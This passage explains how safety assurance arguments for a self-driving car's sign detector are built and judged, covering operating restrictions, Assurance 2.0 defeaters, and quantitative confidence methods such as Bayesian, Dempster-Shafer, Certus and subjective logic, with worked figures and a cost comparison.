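Suppose the team forbids automated driving wherever snow may cover signs. It then tests the car's approach to 300 different signs without snow, and the detector misses none of them completely. The team can be 95% confident that the detector completely misses fewer than about 1% of signs in such conditions. Even that rate may be too high for a car that relies on the detector alone, so the team could also require the car to stop at every sign on an independently made map.

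The restriction has to work for every cause that is still plausible. If low resolution explains the misses, avoiding snow may be enough. But if the cause is an undiscovered bug triggered by bright pixels, a sign in front of a white wall could activate it even when there is no snow. The 300 signs should therefore include some with bright backgrounds, or the restriction should exclude such backgrounds as well. The team attaches its record of the investigation at a claim point beside the restriction and explains why it believes the weakness is confined to snow.

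This approach does not work when failures follow no known pattern, because there is no condition to avoid. In that case, the car should drive itself only if it has protection that works regardless of the cause, such as the map or an attentive driver.

The argument also has to change with experience. Burton and Herd allow developers to loosen restrictions as observations accumulate, but only after repeating the assurance work. If evidence contradicts an assumption, developers may have to tighten restrictions or withdraw the system from service until they have a convincing new argument.

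### Looking for reasons to doubt the argument

People who build a safety argument tend to look for evidence that supports it. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) introduced a method designed to counter this. Evidence must pass a credibility threshold, and every reasoning step must be deductive, meaning that if the supporting claims are true, the claim they support must be true as well. Developers also search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt part of the argument, and record how they dealt with each one.

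The deductive rule makes the coverage claim necessary. Low risk from faults and low risk from insufficiencies do not together imply that the detector is safe, because a third kind of cause might exist. Assurance 2.0 uses side claims to justify the step from subclaims to a conclusion, and the coverage claim can serve as one.

A defeater for the detector might be that the images of obscured signs show leaves and stickers but no snow. The team can resolve it by testing snowy signs or by excluding snow from the top claim. It can also accept the doubt as a residual risk, but must then show that the risk is small.

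The number of resolved defeaters (doubts about the safety argument) is a poor measure of confidence. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 8|10 means that the team has resolved eight of ten defeaters. The notation doesn't define how much confidence each resolved defeater should add. A team could raise 8|10 to 18|20 by listing and resolving ten trivial defeaters, even if one of the two still unresolved is whether the system works in snow.

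Assurance 2.0 also gives no standard way to divide a claim into parts without leaving something out. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing the work into requirements, testing and the period after deployment, then breaking each phase into steps. Every step is examined under six headings borrowed from factory quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. A mislabelling script could appear under "machines" and a shortage of snowy images under "materials". The headings are useful prompts for the coverage claim, but someone could still overlook a gap such as the shortage of snowy images.

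*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to the most advanced general AI models. According to the paper, the method should help compare arguments before a deployment decision, even if it cannot give an absolute probability that the top claim is true. It is still unclear whether the numbers justify the effort. Few people use the method so far. In a survey of 19 practitioners cited in the paper, at most two named it as a way of gaining confidence.

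### Putting a number on confidence

Quantitative methods start with a person's degree of belief in each piece of evidence and calculate a value for the top claim. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in the fault branch, 90% in the insufficiency branch and 80% in the coverage claim. If the doubts are independent and the top claim needs all three, the confidence in it is:

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.684, or about 68%

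A team that forgot the coverage claim would calculate 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%. Leaving out the weakest part of the argument raises the score, so a high score is not evidence that the argument is complete. It is safer to use the scores to compare changes within one argument. Raising confidence in coverage from 80% to 95% would lift the result to about 81%, while perfect confidence in the fault branch would lift it only to 72%, so the team should work on coverage first.

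*A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) estimates how long three such methods would take. The Bayesian method assigns a probability to each piece of evidence and assigns weights to the links between claims. In the method based on Dempster-Shafer theory, the assessor makes two judgements about each piece of evidence: how acceptable the claim is and how sure they are of that. Certus, which Diemert and Weber developed, uses nine levels of belief expressed in words instead of numbers.

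| Method | Decisions, average case | Decisions, worst case | Hours, average case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certus | 390 | 10,141 | 13 |
| Bayesian | 480 | 971 | 14 |
| Dempster-Shafer | 735 | 1,716 | 26 |

The figures are for an argument with about 350 claims and pieces of evidence, close to the average of 370 in six published arguments. They come from a mathematical model, not from timing people at work. Diemert and Weber assumed that each judgement about evidence takes five minutes, that each decision about a reasoning step takes 30 seconds, and that software supplies sensible defaults for four steps in five.

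With Certus, judging the evidence takes 11 of the 13 hours. If each judgement took 30 minutes, which is still quick for a long test report, the total would rise to about 68 hours. The Dempster-Shafer method takes twice as long mainly because the model counts five minutes for each of the two judgements, although an assessor who has just read a report could probably make the second one faster. The study also measures only effort, so it gives no reason to believe any of the three methods produces accurate scores.

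*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes updating confidence in a safety argument while the system operates. Subjective logic separates belief, disbelief and uncertainty, so an assessor can distinguish a claim that nobody has tested from one with strong evidence on both sides. If a car reports a missed sign in snow, confidence in the insufficiency branch should fall. Confidence in the coverage claim should also fall if the cause turns out to be a training tool that nobody had listed.
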